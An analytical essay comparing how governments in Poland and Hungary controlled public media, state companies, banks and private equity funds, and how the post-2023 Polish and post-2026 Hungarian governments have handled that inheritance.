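The practical defence is stronger. If the coalition had waited for a president who would sign a new law, it would probably still be waiting, because Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, succeeded Duda in August 2025. The previous government's appointees would have been running TVP during the 2024 and 2025 elections. But any new government can say the same about its predecessor, which is also the problem with the pledge to dismiss company boards.

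Judges disagreed about the takeover along the lines of the country's wider dispute over its courts. In January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, by then made up of judges Law and Justice had chosen, held that the minister could not liquidate public broadcasters. The government refused to recognise the ruling. In April an ordinary court confirmed that TVP was in liquidation, and between December 2024 and February 2025 Warsaw courts upheld the December 2023 appointments, State Media Monitor reports.

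The dispute over TVP's supervisory board continued after those judgments. In February 2026 the KRRiT asked the ministry why TVP was keeping its registered board away from its premises and documents, according to KRRiT's *The Ongoing Sham Liquidation and Unresolved Problems* (2026). The ministry answered that the court proceedings to register the new members were still under way. The State Media Monitor entry lists Zemła and two colleagues as the board. More than two years after the takeover, the people supervising TVP were still not those named in the court register. TVP and the KRRiT were still arguing about missing register entries in November 2026, when TVP attacked the regulator's objections to its plans for 2027, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *TVP odpowiada KRRiT* (2026).

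Criminal complaints have so far failed. In October 2026 Warsaw prosecutors refused to investigate whether the liquidation was genuine, and the KRRiT said it would challenge the refusal in court, according to *Prokuratura odmawia zbadania likwidacji TVP. KRRiT zapowiada* (2026) on Fronda, a conservative Catholic site. On 1 December Wirtualna Polska's *Koniec śledztwa ws. przejęcia TVP. Sienkiewicz triumfuje* (2026) reported that prosecutors had dropped part of a separate inquiry into the takeover. These decisions carry less weight than a court judgment, particularly because Law and Justice put the prosecution service under the justice minister in 2016.

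### Nearly three years in liquidation

The KRRiT calls the liquidation a sham, and it is hard to disagree. TVP hires staff, commissions programmes and is planning a new building for its regional station in Olsztyn. The government barely hides this, since its culture minister has said the liquidation will end when a new media law takes effect.

This leaves TVP more dependent on the minister than an ordinary public broadcaster would be. The minister appoints the liquidator and provides much of the money. Culture ministry grants were about 1.66 billion zloty in 2025, or 43% of TVP's total income, and by late September 2026 the ministry had granted another 1.33 billion. That month TVP was late in paying some of its contributors and blamed a grant instalment that had not yet arrived. The European Commission said in its 2026 rule of law report that the governance of Polish public media continues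 to reflect political choices.

The licence fee was the one strong source of leverage left to the KRRiT, whose members took office in 2022 under the previous government. In early 2024 the KRRiT stopped passing the money to the broadcasters. Courts allowed it to hold the money in deposit during the litigation, and more than 316 million zloty, including about 174 million meant for TVP, was still there in mid-2026. In November 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court upheld a judgment quashing the decision to withhold the money, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *TVP wygrała w sądzie z KRRiT. Chodzi o zaległe pieniądze z abonamentu* (2026). A month earlier the same court had rejected a complaint by Radio Lublin, a regional public station, about its share for the first half of 2024, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *KRRiT wygrywa przed NSA z nadawcą publicznym* (2026).

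Parliament has tried to remove the regulator's members, who lose their seats early if both chambers reject their annual report and the president agrees. Members have been removed this way only once, in 2010, when President Bronisław Komorowski sided with parliament. The chambers rejected the reports for 2024 and 2025, but Nawrocki refused both times to end the members' terms, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent ratuje KRRiT wbrew sejmowi i senatowi. Karol Nawrocki podjął decyzję* (2026). The current members can therefore stay until October 2028, a year after the next parliamentary election is due.

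Whether this counts as entrenchment is debatable, since an independent regulator is supposed to outlast the government that chose it. The Senate also picked one of the KRRiT's four active members, Tadeusz Kowalski, when the parties now in government controlled that chamber. All four must agree to pass a resolution, so decisions such as the July 2026 rejection of TVP's request to change its plans for two international channels, TVP Polonia and TVP Wilno, needed his support. That makes it harder to dismiss the regulator as an arm of Law and Justice.

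TVP's coverage seems less partisan than it was, though it isn't neutral. The European Commission recorded less polarising and biased content in public media over the two years before its 2026 report. In January 2024 Demagog, a fact-checking association, compared TVP's new bulletin, *19:30*, with those of two private channels. It found that *19:30* had ignored pro-opposition demonstrations, broadcast an unconfirmed claim about the president and shown internet memes mocking him, which neither competitor had shown.

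KRRiT's *Biased current affairs programming on TVP SA in liquidation*, published in January 2026, was harsher. It reviewed 30 editions of six discussion programmes from autumn 2025 and classed 71% of their coverage of the opposition as negative and accusatory and 10% as neutral. KRRiT chose the programmes itself and was in a legal fight with TVP at the time, and opinionated talk shows are weak evidence about the main news. Even so, the sample's strong tilt towards the government falls short of what the coalition promised. The State Media Monitor entry finds real concerns about bias but no conclusive evidence that the government imposes an editorial line, and it has moved TVP out of its "state-controlled" category only provisionally.

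The government's permanent solution is a bill that the culture ministry published in December 2025:

- It would abolish the National Media Council and the licence fee, and give public media at least 2.5 billion zloty a year from the budget.
- The KRRiT would grow to nine members with staggered six-year terms. The Sejm would choose four, the Senate two and the president three.
- The KRRiT would appoint a single manager for each broadcaster for five years, on the recommendation of a competition committee. Recent party members and election candidates could not apply.

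Under this plan, a coalition that won both chambers could eventually fill six of the nine seats. Staggered terms would make it wait, and candidates would need support from industry organisations and face a public hearing. The bill would protect public television against the effects of a single election much better than either the 2016 council or the current liquidation. But the finance ministry has pointed out that the bill has no identified source of funding, and by September 2026 the government had not sent it to the Sejm. If it passes, a presidential veto is likely. The Media and Journalism Research Center (2025), which also runs State Media Monitor, says the prospect of a veto has stalled the wider media reform.

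### Orlen buys the regional newspapers

It was clear who controlled TVP, but control of the newspapers came through Orlen, a listed company that was mostly privately owned. On 7 December 2020 Orlen announced that it was buying Polska Press from the German publisher Verlagsgruppe Passau. Polska Press had 20 of Poland's 24 regional dailies, 120 weeklies and 500 websites with 17.4 million users, according to DW's *Polish state-run oil company buys leading media group* (2020) and another DW report.

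Orlen paid 210 million zloty for Polska Press, a price that valued the company itself at 131 million, according to State Media Monitor's *Polska Press* (2026). The state then held 27.5% of Orlen, so its share of the cost was about 58 million. As when PZU bought into banks, none of the money came from the state budget.

Orlen's chief executive, Daniel Obajtek, presented the deal as marketing, saying the group's readers would help Orlen attract customers. The company also talked of using big data to develop its shops and petrol stations. This made some sense for a company with a large retail network, but people had expected a politically motivated purchase for years. In July 2019, according to Warsaw Business Journal, the journalist Marcin Meller predicted that the governing camp would go after Polska Press first because local papers matter so much in local elections.

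The competition authority, UOKiK, approved the purchase on 5 February 2021, and Orlen completed it in early March. On 5 March the Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, appealed against the approval. He argued that UOKiK had treated newspapers mainly as advertising space and had ignored the effect on press freedom. On 8 April the competition court in Warsaw suspended the approval until it could decide the case. Orlen and Polska Press replied that the order had no practical effect because the deal was already complete.

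Three weeks later, on 29 April, three regional editors-in-chief lost their jobs: Jerzy Sułowski at *Gazeta Krakowska*, Marek Twaróg at *Dziennik Zachodni* and Stanisław Sowa at *Nowiny*. *Kurier Lubelski* had a new editor in May. When Notes from Poland's *Polish state oil giant completes media takeover* (2021) reported that the deal was complete, the group's editor-in-chief was still promising independent journalism.

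The court dismissed the ombudsman's case in June 2022. It held that competition law allows only economic criteria, so media pluralism, although a constitutional value, was irrelevant to the decision. It did not find that the purchase was harmless to press freedom. The ombudsman did not appeal, but asked parliament to let an independent body assess press mergers. *Poland* (Głowacki, Gajlewicz-Korab and Sidyk-Furman, 2025), a country report on media ownership, mentions a similar proposal to make the competition authority, UOKiK, consult the broadcasting regulator, the KRRiT. That would fill the legal gap, but it would give the most sensitive part of the decision to a regulator whose independence the two main political camps dispute.

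The strongest evidence of what readers then saw comes from the 2023 election. That autumn several Polska Press titles refused paid advertisements from two opposition groups, the Left and the centrist Third Way, claiming that their values conflicted with the papers' editorial line. Polish press law lets publishers refuse advertisements on that ground, but an Orlen audit under the company's new management concluded that the publisher's board had created a mechanism for blocking opposition advertising, and that the takeover may have had a political purpose. In April 2025 Polska Press reported four former board members and a former company representative to prosecutors.

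The new management had an interest in blaming the old one, but evidence other than its audit shows that the papers refused the advertisements. The dismissals show who had power over the newsrooms, and an editor who saw three colleagues go in a day might well have become more careful, but it is harder to tell from this how much the articles changed.

In February 2023 Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, put Orlen under observation because of the risk to press freedom. It ended the observation two years later, after its ethics council cited Orlen's new management and the plan to sell the papers. The council thought these changes could strengthen editorial freedom, but it did not certify that the papers had become independent.

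### The argument for repolonisation

Kaczyński wanted less foreign ownership of Polish media, and Law and Justice politicians celebrated the Polska Press deal as a step towards that aim, which they called "repolonisation". The party had used the same word for buying back banks.

Parts of the case are reasonable. A single German company owned five in six of the country's regional dailies, and its managers did not answer to Polish readers in any obvious way. Many conservatives also believed that private media had a liberal bias and underrepresented their views. If they were right, an owner with different sympathies could make the press as a whole more balanced, even if some titles became less so. Szwed rejects this argument but notes that some observers accepted it.

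The purchase did not reduce concentration. The same 20 dailies stayed under one owner, whose supervisory board now depended on a minister. If foreign influence was the problem, the remedy could have been limits on concentration or a private Polish buyer. Verlagsgruppe Passau was selling voluntarily, and its managing partner said it wanted to grow in Germany. Critics quoted by Daily Sabah feared that the newspapers would become the party's mouthpiece, as they said state television had.

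The blocked advertisements are evidence for the critics' view. A foreign publisher might have refused them too, but it would not have had a minister to please before an election. Law and Justice did not always persuade its allies, however. In 2021 parliament passed a bill that would have forced the American company Discovery to give up control of TVN, the main private channel critical of the government, but Duda vetoed it.

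### What the new management did with the titles

Most of the regional editors-in-chief left in February 2024, and only three kept their jobs. Orlen replaced the publisher's management the following month. The company then recruited editors for 20 titles by open competition, which it says was a first for the group, and received more than 210 applications. Twaróg, dismissed from *Dziennik Zachodni* in 2021, returned in July 2024 as group editor-in-chief, a post that no longer carried a seat on the management board. Polska Press also stopped working with commentators who were active politicians. State Media Monitor has found no documented case of sustained political direction of the papers since then.

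The company's management is less clearly separate from politics. Elżbieta Żuraw, who joined the board in March 2024 and became acting president in August 2026, is a Left councillor in Łódź and was one of the party's regional deputy leaders until November 2025. Polska Press publishes two of the city's daily papers, which cover the council. Żuraw says that a thick wall separates her from the newsrooms, and Orlen says that she does not supervise editorial content. In September, Orlen opened a competition for a permanent president and allowed five days for applications. The conditions excluded members of party governing bodies, and Żuraw did not apply.

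Orlen says that it wants to sell the publisher, but the date keeps moving:

- In 2024 chief executive Ireneusz Fąfara said that a sale would follow about a year of restructuring, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Orlen*.
- In January 2025 he called the purchase a "bad and unnecessary investment" and expected the sale process to begin around June or July.
- In September 2025 the state assets minister confirmed that restructuring still had to come first, Notes from Poland (2025) reported. By November Fąfara hoped to go to market in 2026.
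- In June 2026 the trade magazine Press reported that the publisher might stay with Orlen until the end of the parliamentary term, because it was still struggling to become profitable.

Orlen has a commercial reason to delay selling Polska Press, because a buyer would pay little for it in its current state. The company lost 81 million zloty in 2024 and 42 million in 2025, together nearly three fifths of what Orlen paid for it. Its regional dailies sold only about 51,500 copies between them in the first half of 2026. In February 2026 Fąfara said that lower costs would make the company easier to get rid of, according to Do Rzeczy's *Duża spółka medialna na sprzedaż. Koncern ujawnia*.

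Restructuring has also hurt journalism. Unions counted nearly 300 job cuts between the start of 2024 and February 2026, and employees claimed in an anonymous letter that newsrooms had half as many staff as three years earlier. Orlen said employment had fallen by about 9% over two years and that nearly half of those who left had chosen to go.

If Orlen does not sell the newspapers before the 2027 election, the next government will control them through a larger stake in the company than the Law and Justice government had when Orlen bought them. The competitions for editors and the other safeguards are company practice, and a new board could drop them. A sale would also reopen the question of repolonisation, since both foreign and Polish companies have shown interest.

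### Advertising by state companies

A government can also influence media it does not own, through the advertising budgets of the companies it controls. Newspapers are vulnerable to this because their income comes mostly from advertising. In 2025 Polska Press earned 122 million zloty from advertising and 47 million from selling printed titles. A state company that moves its advertising elsewhere can always say the decision was commercial, and the newspaper can rarely prove otherwise.

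According to Piątek's *The illiberal model of state capitalism in Poland* (2023), state companies were the most important advertisers in pro-government media under Law and Justice. He says their advertising budgets went largely to friendly outlets without economic justification, and he counts this among his examples of "grand corruption". He cites an earlier publication for this claim and gives no sums for individual titles. Comparing each outlet's share of state advertising with its share of the audience would test the claim.

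One of the few published sums comes from the investigative site Oko.press, which reported in 2023 that Orlen had paid RMF FM tens of millions of zloty and was one of its biggest advertisers. Głowacki and colleagues cite the case as an example of hidden influence. But RMF FM is Poland's largest radio station, so a petrol company would have good reason to advertise there anyway. It also belongs to a German group, which is awkward for a party that wanted less foreign influence in the media. The payments meant the station had a lot to lose by annoying Orlen, but they don't establish that it softened its coverage.

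In these years Orlen also owned most of Ruch, a newspaper distributor and kiosk chain, and had set up an advertising agency, Sigma Bis, with the insurer PZU. It could therefore publish a newspaper, distribute competing papers and buy advertising space in all of them. In 2024 Orlen's new management was considering selling Ruch and Sigma Bis.

Ownership does not always bring influence. The pension company of state-controlled PZU is the largest shareholder by capital in Agora, which publishes *Gazeta Wyborcza*, the daily most hostile to Law and Justice, according to Głowacki and colleagues. The newspaper remained hostile throughout the party's time in office. It may now be more vulnerable. Agora closed its last printing plant, and Polska Press has printed the newspaper since September 2025, so a future government that controlled Orlen would also control the presses.

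Public bodies still pay for favourable airtime, or at least for airtime they could have had for nothing. The defence ministry paid TVP nearly 900,000 zloty to produce and broadcast the Armed Forces Day celebrations, and the KRRiT objected that this was part of the broadcaster's basic duties. It is much harder to check whether state companies have spread their advertising more fairly since 2023. Polish media companies must disclose state grants and loans in their accounts, but not what they earn from state companies' advertisements. The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires public bodies to publish such spending. In December 2025, Głowacki and colleagues wrote that Poland had yet to adopt it.

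## Hungary's state companies, banks and government allies

Tusk's government inherited Polska Press because Law and Justice had left it in a state-controlled company. In Hungary, Orbán's governments kept much of the energy industry state-owned, but also helped allied businessmen acquire banks, a telephone company and defence firms, often with state money. Fidesz lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza Party. The new government gained control of the state companies at once, but the businessmen kept their shares.

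### How public money built MBH Bank

MBH is Hungary's second-largest bank, with 2.4 million clients and 400 branches. Its largest owner is Lőrinc Mészáros, a businessman from Felcsút, the village where Orbán grew up. Budapest Bank, MKB and the Takarék group of savings cooperatives merged to form it in 2022 and 2023. Daily News Hungary traces where the money came from, summarising an analysis by the Hungarian site Válasz Online.

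In 2013 the government put 136 billion forints (about $370 million) into integrating the savings cooperatives, which were small local lenders. The money was held in government bonds and had grown with interest to 188 billion by 2020. The state could have taken it back at that point, but it counted towards the Takarék group's capital instead, and the state received bonds in the holding company that carried out the merger. Bonds carry no vote, so the state financed the bank without gaining influence over it.

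The owners can use this money for 20 years and pay only the interest rate the government pays on its own bonds. Analysts put the benefit at about 10 billion forints a year, or 200 billion in all. Their estimate assumes private investors would have wanted roughly five percentage points more in interest, which is plausible for money that serves as a bank's capital. The 200 billion is the sum of 20 equal yearly amounts, so the benefit is worth less than that in today's money.

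The state also contributed Budapest Bank. It had already spent several hundred billion forints stabilising MKB, then sold it for 37 billion to a group around Mészáros and Ádám Matolcsy, son of the central bank governor. The rescue cost does not prove that the price was too low, since such a troubled bank may not have been worth much. Under Orbán, the annual dividends from Mészáros's bank became comparable to that price, although they came from the whole merged bank, not just MKB. In April 2026, after the election, the shareholders decided to take no dividend from the 2025 profit.

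MBH was the largest part of a wider change in Hungarian banking. Várhegyi reports in her study of bank ownership, *Tulajdonosi és piacszerkezeti változások a magyar bankszektorban*, that the share of the sector's assets that was tied to the political leadership and served it rose from 4% in 2010 to 29% in 2022. She counts the expansion of state banks as one of the ways this happened, so the figure does not measure private gain alone.

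### Who owns MBH

Válasz Online counted nearly 70% of MBH for Mészáros and 20% for the state. The bank's own list for 30 October 2026, which Portfolio's *Magyar Péter kijelentette* (2026) reproduces, is different:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| Mészáros, through several companies | 45.75% |
| Hungarian state, through the investment company Corvinus | 15.01% |
| CEE Paramount Equity (two owners) | 10.62% |
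| Pinnacle Asset Group (a private equity fund) | 6.20% |
| Hungary Apex Investments (József Vida) | 6.19% |
| Employee share programme | 5.00% |
| Small investors and the bank's own shares | 11.23% |

The state's share fell because it sold 5% in November 2025. Figures for Mészáros's share differ depending on who counts as part of his circle. The large holders other than the state together own 73.76%, so a figure near 70% for him includes almost all of their shares.

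In September 2026 a fund under Ádám Matolcsy's influence acquired 6.2% of MBH, according to Népszava's *Matolcsy Ádám újra megjelent az MBH tulajdonosi körében* (2026). The seller was a fund run by the company of József Tamás Kertész, whom the newspaper describes as Mészáros's regular lawyer. Matolcsy's circle had once owned about 23% of the bank, and Válasz Online's theory is that Mészáros never fully paid for that stake. By the end of October the bank's shareholder list showed a fund with a different name behind the same 6.2%.

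Mészáros hardly needs the disputed shares. The other shareholders could outvote his 45.75% only if turnout at the shareholder meeting exceeded 91.5% and nearly all of those present voted against him.

In November 2025 the state company sold 16.1 million shares to the employee share programme. Népszava's *Transparency International* reports that Transparency International's Hungarian branch calculated the shares were worth 92 billion forints at that day's closing price, but the state company accepted 42 billion. The programme paid with money it had received from MBH. The contract ruled out any later challenge on the ground that the price was grossly out of proportion to the shares' value.

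Sellers of large blocks often accept a discount, and only a quarter of MBH's shares trade freely, so the market price may overstate the bank's value. Even so, a discount of more than half is hard to explain. An expert report justified the price, but neither Transparency International nor the former member of parliament Ákos Hadházy, who won a court case to obtain the contract, could get the report.

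### State money in private funds

The state owns the Hungarian Development Bank (MFB) and Eximbank, which finances exports. Besides lending, both banks invested in private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy companies. A private management company runs each fund, and outsiders often cannot find out who the other investors are.

In April 2026 Transparency International published figures from a document it had obtained through a public-interest disclosure. Four state institutions, including MFB and Eximbank's investment arm, had committed 2,645 billion forints (about €7.3 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate) to 99 funds since 2013, according to Portfolio's *Több mint 2600 milliárd forint közpénz vándorolt magántőkealapokba* (2026). The amount actually paid out may be much lower. MFB and its subsidiary made about 82% of the commitments, and fund exposures made up around 40% of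 MFB's balance sheet. MFB financed most of its investments by issuing bonds, although the funds may return nothing for more than ten years.

Two fund managers close to István Tiborcz, Orbán's son-in-law, received commitments of 381 billion forints, or 14% of the total. Another 85 billion went to funds run by Trustify, a firm that Portfolio links to Márton Nagy, Orbán's economy minister. Commitments were highest for funds that started in 2021, at 718 billion, and reached 569 billion in 2025. Both years came just before an election, but 2021 was also the second year of the pandemic, when many governments were supporting companies.

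In an earlier study of 194 private equity funds, Transparency International identified the people behind 46 of 60 fund managers, and most were close to the government. Daily News Hungary's *Private equity funds in Hungary got more money* reports that five state-backed institutions had invested in 51 of those funds. The European Commission opened an infringement case over the funds' hidden ownership. The Orbán government promised to disclose the owners, but only from July 2026, after the election.

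States often support young companies through funds, and investors in funds normally leave decisions to the manager. A state that can't outvote the manager also can't order the fund to buy a newspaper. This is a fair defence of the arrangement if the state picks the managers carefully, because that choice is then its main protection.

Evidence from the Baross Gábor capital programme, which the government launched in 2023, suggests that it often did not. In two of the programme's three parts it chose the funds without open competition and committed 388 billion forints to eleven of them. Transparency International won several court cases to get the files and studied five funds in detail, which together held 281 billion in commitments. Portfolio's *Különös történések a magántőkealapoknál* (2026) gives its main findings:

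- The state typically supplied 70% of the money but had only 20–50% of the votes.
- None of the files documented a proper risk assessment separate from the investment decision. In one case the risk manager's opinion repeated the proposal word for word.
- The largest fund bought a company that had already been losing billions of forints before the investment.

In July 2026 Transparency International filed a criminal complaint, which doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The Hungarian state could supply most of a fund's capital and still lose a vote, whereas Poland's treasury could control ORLEN with less than a third of its capital. A new minister who takes over such an investment cannot dismiss the manager merely by holding 70% of the capital. Nor can the state wait a few months for the funds to end, since ten of the eleven run until dates between 2031 and 2040 and the other has no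 end date.

State money also helped build up 4iG, a technology company close to the government. In 2023 4iG bought 51% of Vodafone's Hungarian business and the state bought the other 49%, in a deal worth 660 billion forints. 4iG borrowed €750 million of its share from Eximbank, which was passing on money from a group of other lenders, according to Daily News Hungary's *Huge debts*. The government later sold 4iG several state defence companies, arguing that 4iG could raise capital for them more easily than the state could. During that sale, Eximbank and Széchenyi Funds, another state investor, put 37 billion forints into a private equity fund close to 4iG's chairman, Gellért Jászai, partly in secret, according to *Billions in state funds secretly channeled to Viktor Orbán's favourite company* by the investigative site Direkt36. The state was therefore supplying some of the capital that it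 had said 4iG could raise more easily.

In 2018 Széchenyi Funds deposited public money in a bank owned by a cousin of the central bank governor, György Matolcsy, and lost nearly 7 billion forints, according to Direkt36's *It is rare to see in such detail the astonishing disappearance*. The loss endangered the whole company, which asked the finance ministry for urgent help in 2020.

### Advertising and the friendly press

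Private owners close to Orbán's government controlled many newspapers, so the government did not need a company like Orlen to own them. In 2018 these owners handed a large number of their titles to a single foundation, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The government could support such outlets by buying advertising in them.

Liberties (2026), a network of European civil liberties groups, writes that centralised state advertising in Hungary continued to work in 2025 as "a de facto subsidy scheme for pro-government media" and that public broadcasters remained a tool of government communication. Central control lets one office reward or punish an outlet across all the advertising that public bodies buy. In Poland, by contrast, a newspaper that had lost Orlen's advertising might still have kept that of a bank whose managers were less keen to please the minister. In December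 2025 the European Commission opened a case against Hungary for failing to comply with the European Media Freedom Act and EU broadcasting rules.

A new Hungarian government can't appoint the editors of KESMA's newspapers, as Orlen's new management did at Polska Press in Poland, because KESMA is a foundation and has no shares for the state to vote. But the new government takes over the state's advertising budgets, and it can stop buying space in those papers the day it takes office. If the papers depended on that money, they would struggle financially even if the government only meant to spend fairly.

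Newspapers that had supported Orbán were still defending his record and attacking Magyar in the summer of 2026. They were also a main outlet for the argument that his economic policy had been good for the country.

### The case for national ownership

Világgazdaság's *Itt a lista* (2026), which relays an article from the pro-Fidesz daily *Magyar Nemzet*, argues that left-wing and liberal governments privatised nearly 190 companies for only 756 billion forints between 2002 and 2010, including the airport operator, the airline Malév and several banks. It says that foreign companies bought much of the energy industry and that the state guaranteed them high returns through long contracts. It adds that, until 2012, Hungarian households paid the highest energy prices in the EU, adjusted for purchasing power.

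Orbán's government cut household bills and bought back energy companies. In 2011 it acquired 21.22% of the oil company MOL from the Russian company Surgutneftegas. It bought a majority of Budapest's airport in 2024, when Orbán said that a country should never give away something it has only one of. Fidesz could also point out that foreign banks held a large part of the market before 2010, and that many governments expanded their development banks after the financial crisis, as Várhegyi notes.

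The argument is strongest for energy. MVM, the energy group, is wholly owned by the state and has more than 19,000 employees and over 10 million customers. It decided to pay 207.5 billion forints in dividends for 2025, all of which goes to the budget. The fall in household bills is weaker evidence, because a government can cap energy prices without owning the companies.

The argument is much weaker for banks and telecoms, because "national" ownership there meant Hungarian owners, not necessarily the public. When 4iG and the state bought Vodafone, Nagy said the government wanted majority national ownership in strategic industries, as it already had in banking, energy and the media. By that definition MBH is a success, since its largest shareholder is Hungarian. But most of the profit goes to private owners, and the state, which helped create the bank, could not outvote them. Even in MOL's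 case, the state later moved some of its shares to foundations, along with shares in the drug company Richter.

### Dismissals and new rules in 2026

In July 2026, István Kapitány, the new economy and energy minister, dismissed the head of Eximbank on a Monday and MVM's chief executive, Károly Mátrai, and chair, Gábor Czepek, the next day. He announced the MVM dismissals on social media. Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli bejelentés* complained that Kapitány had said beforehand that he would review Eximbank but had given no warning of the dismissals at MVM. The newspaper accepted that the government had every right to choose the people it worked with, and compared the move with the replacement of Polish energy bosses after 2023.

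Czepek had been a deputy minister in Orbán's energy ministry, so his departure is unsurprising. Mátrai had run the company since January 2023. Kapitány gave no reason for either dismissal and did not say how he would choose their successors. Not all of Tisza's appointees are party loyalists. Népszava reported that Kapitány hired Eximbank's new chief executive directly from MBH, which may have disappointed supporters of a clean break.

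On 23 July Magyar announced limits on the rewards of these jobs, which TASR's *Maďarská vláda zníži počet manažérov v štátnych podnikoch a ich odmeny* describes:

- State companies will reduce their boards to the minimum size that the law allows.
- Senior managers will earn less than 3.6 million forints (€9,900) a month, slightly below the prime minister's total pay. Some had earned seven or eight million, plus annual bonuses of 20%.
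- Ministers and state secretaries may still sit on company boards but will no longer receive any pay for it. Deputy state secretaries will get half the usual fee.

Magyar expects to save tens of billions of forints a year. Smaller boards and unpaid seats also leave a party with fewer and less attractive posts to hand out. But the pay limit could make it harder to recruit good managers. MVM had revenue of 3,814 billion forints in 2025, and a private company of that size would pay its chief executive far more than €9,900 a month. If able candidates refuse, a minister may end up with people who want the post for other reasons. None of these rules stops a minister from dismissing managers overnight.

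MFB received stronger protection through an amendment to its founding act, which came into force on 19 July. Most of the amendment's rules address practices of previous years, as the law firm CMS explains in *Hungary passes law strengthening Hungarian Development Bank's transparency*. MFB may lend or give guarantees only to clients whose ultimate owners it can identify. It must choose fund managers through an open and public process and publish its reasons for each new programme. The government can no longer guarantee MFB's borrowing through secret resolutions.

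The amendment also allows the minister to remove members of either board only on grounds listed in the law, though the minister still appoints them. Removing a member of the board of directors also requires a written proposal from the supervisory board. Nobody in political service may sit on either board, or join one within six months of leaving politics. mfor.hu's *Sorcsere történt a kormány kulcsintézményének igazgatóságában* reports that three state secretaries and deputy state secretaries resigned as directors on 27 July, and that the minister appointed three replacements for five years.

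Those terms run until July 2031, more than a year after the next general election is due. Tisza's appointees could therefore stay on under a Fidesz government, as the members of Poland's broadcasting regulator did under Tusk's. Such terms protect a partisan board as much as an expert one. The protection is easier to defend here because politicians are barred from serving as directors, but Tisza's minister chose the directors, and a later parliamentary majority could change the law.

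The government had a strong outside reason to accept these limits. Dávid Vitézy, the transport and investment minister, said that reform was a condition for MFB to handle €2 billion of new EU money, according to Portfolio's *Átalakítja a kormány az MFB működését, megjelent a törvényjavaslat* (2026). Poland's appointments bill had no such condition attached and stalled. The EU money also makes MFB larger than it was when Fidesz left office, with a capital increase of about 600 billion forints.

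### What the new managers found

By October MFB had reviewed or was reviewing more than 600 transactions and nearly 80 funds. Its chief executive, János Gerendás, said the bank's exposure was heavily concentrated in a few business circles close to the previous government, and the risk was hard to quantify. Eximbank's chief executive, Zalán Kiss, said its portfolio had multiplied over four or five years while the share that supported exports had fallen sharply. Portfolio's *Még nem jött el a hitelezési fordulat a vállalkozásoknál* (2026) reports both remarks.

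Whether the state lost money is much less certain. On 9 October Kapitány announced two criminal complaints over Eximbank investments of 166 billion forints. One concerns a fund in which Eximbank had invested 56 billion. Kapitány said that, by the bank's own valuation, only 22.5 billion was left, and that the fund manager's fees had risen to about 1.4 billion a year. He also said that the fund manager's owner had personal ties to Antal Rogán, one of Orbán's most powerful ministers.

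The manager, GB & Partners, replied that the fund's audited value was 41.2 billion forints at the end of 2025, and that nobody could call the difference a loss when the fund had about four years left to run. It added that Eximbank took part in advance in every decision to buy or sell, according to Portfolio's *Reagált az Exim alapkezelője Kapitány István szavaira* (2026). The two valuations are so far apart that at least one must rest on doubtful assumptions. Even the manager's figure is about 15 billion forints below what Kapitány says the bank put in.

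In November Kapitány made a larger announcement about Eximbank's loans to businesses close to the old government. In *Kapitány István súlyos NER-es hitelekről tett bejelentést*, an article for the news site Index, Szabó (2026) compared cases worth 1,300 billion forints with provisions of only 14 billion and asked whether there had been any loss at all. Provisions are what a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover in full, and these cover about 1% of the sum. Eximbank told Index that it saw no financial danger (Szabó, *NER-es hitelek, ezermilliárdos ügyletek*, 2026). The bank's statement deserves some weight, because its chief executive owed his job to the minister making the accusations.

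But a loan can do damage even if the borrower repays it. If a state bank lends cheaply to a minister's friend, the friend can buy companies that a competitor without such a loan could not afford. The bank would record no loss, but the friend would own more of the economy.

### The asset recovery office

Tisza campaigned on recovering what Fidesz's allies had taken. On 28 July 2026 parliament voted 143 to 47 to create the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office (NVVH). An earlier constitutional amendment made it an independent body accountable to parliament, not the government. Tisza could pass that amendment because it had the required majority, which Tusk never had in Poland.

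The office begins with a risk assessment. It must investigate any company that, together with related firms, earned at least 75% of its net revenue from public contracts, subsidies or EU funds in any of the previous five tax years. According to CMS's *Hungary adopts Act on National Asset Recovery Protection and amends Fundamental Law*, an investigation may last up to 18 months, and a company that deliberately refuses to cooperate risks fines of up to 5 billion forints, which it can challenge in court. If the office finds signs of a crime, it can take over the case and act as prosecutor.

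While it investigates, the office can also place a company under supervision if public assets would otherwise be at risk. A supervisor must then countersign the company's financial commitments, which are void without that signature. This gives the state a veto over a private company's commitments even if it owns no shares in the company. The supervision order may also let the supervisor take decisions that belong to the company's own governing body.

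The law requires the office to review each supervision order at least every six months and lift it when the reasons for it end. If a court annuls a supervisor's decision, the state must compensate the company or its owner for the losses. These protections are better than those Polish or Hungarian shareholders had against a hostile minister, but a company may lose customers and lenders long before a court rules, especially since the office has to publish the order.

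Telex's *Hungarian President signs law establishing National Asset Recovery and Protection Agency* reports that Fidesz politicians say the office exists to persecute people for their political beliefs, and Pester Lloyd's *Regierung startet Sparprogramm für Staatsunternehmen* (2026) records the party's phrase "political police". The objection has some force, because parliament elects the office's leaders and Tisza's majority could choose them without other parties' votes. The 75% test does not mention politics, but most companies that depended on public contracts between 2021 and 2025 did so under Fidesz. In a few years the test will start to cover companies that prosper under Tisza, if the office's leaders are then willing to apply it. Their constitutional status, which protects them from Magyar, would also protect them from his successor.

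### The state's attempt to regain MBH

MBH's chief executive, Zsolt Barna, said after the election that the bank ran on a purely commercial basis and that political change would not affect its market position, according to Pénzcentrum's *Ez várhat az MBH-ra a kormányváltás után* (2026). Depositors seem to have disagreed, since the bank's deposits fell by 7.1% in the first half of 2026 while deposits across the sector rose by 4.9%, according to Népszava's *Veszteségbe fordult az MBH működése* (2026). MBH also made an after-tax loss of about 23 billion forints, but this is weak evidence that the change of government hurt the bank, because bank taxes and an interest rate cap that Fidesz had raised or extended cost it much more than the amount it lost.

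The government's shares gave it little more than a voice on the supervisory board. On 12 October shareholders elected its candidate, István Hamecz, a former central bank economist who had also worked for the bank OTP and for Richter. MBH's own board had supported him, according to Világgazdaság's *Rendkívüli közgyűlés* (2026). Shareholders also elected Csaba Fenyvesi, who was the Orbán government's commissioner for the steel industry until May. Four days later Mészáros's daughter Beatrix left her job as deputy chief executive, according to 444's *Megszűnt Mészáros Lőrinc lányának a munkaviszonya az MBH Banknál* (2026). The bank did not give a reason for her departure.

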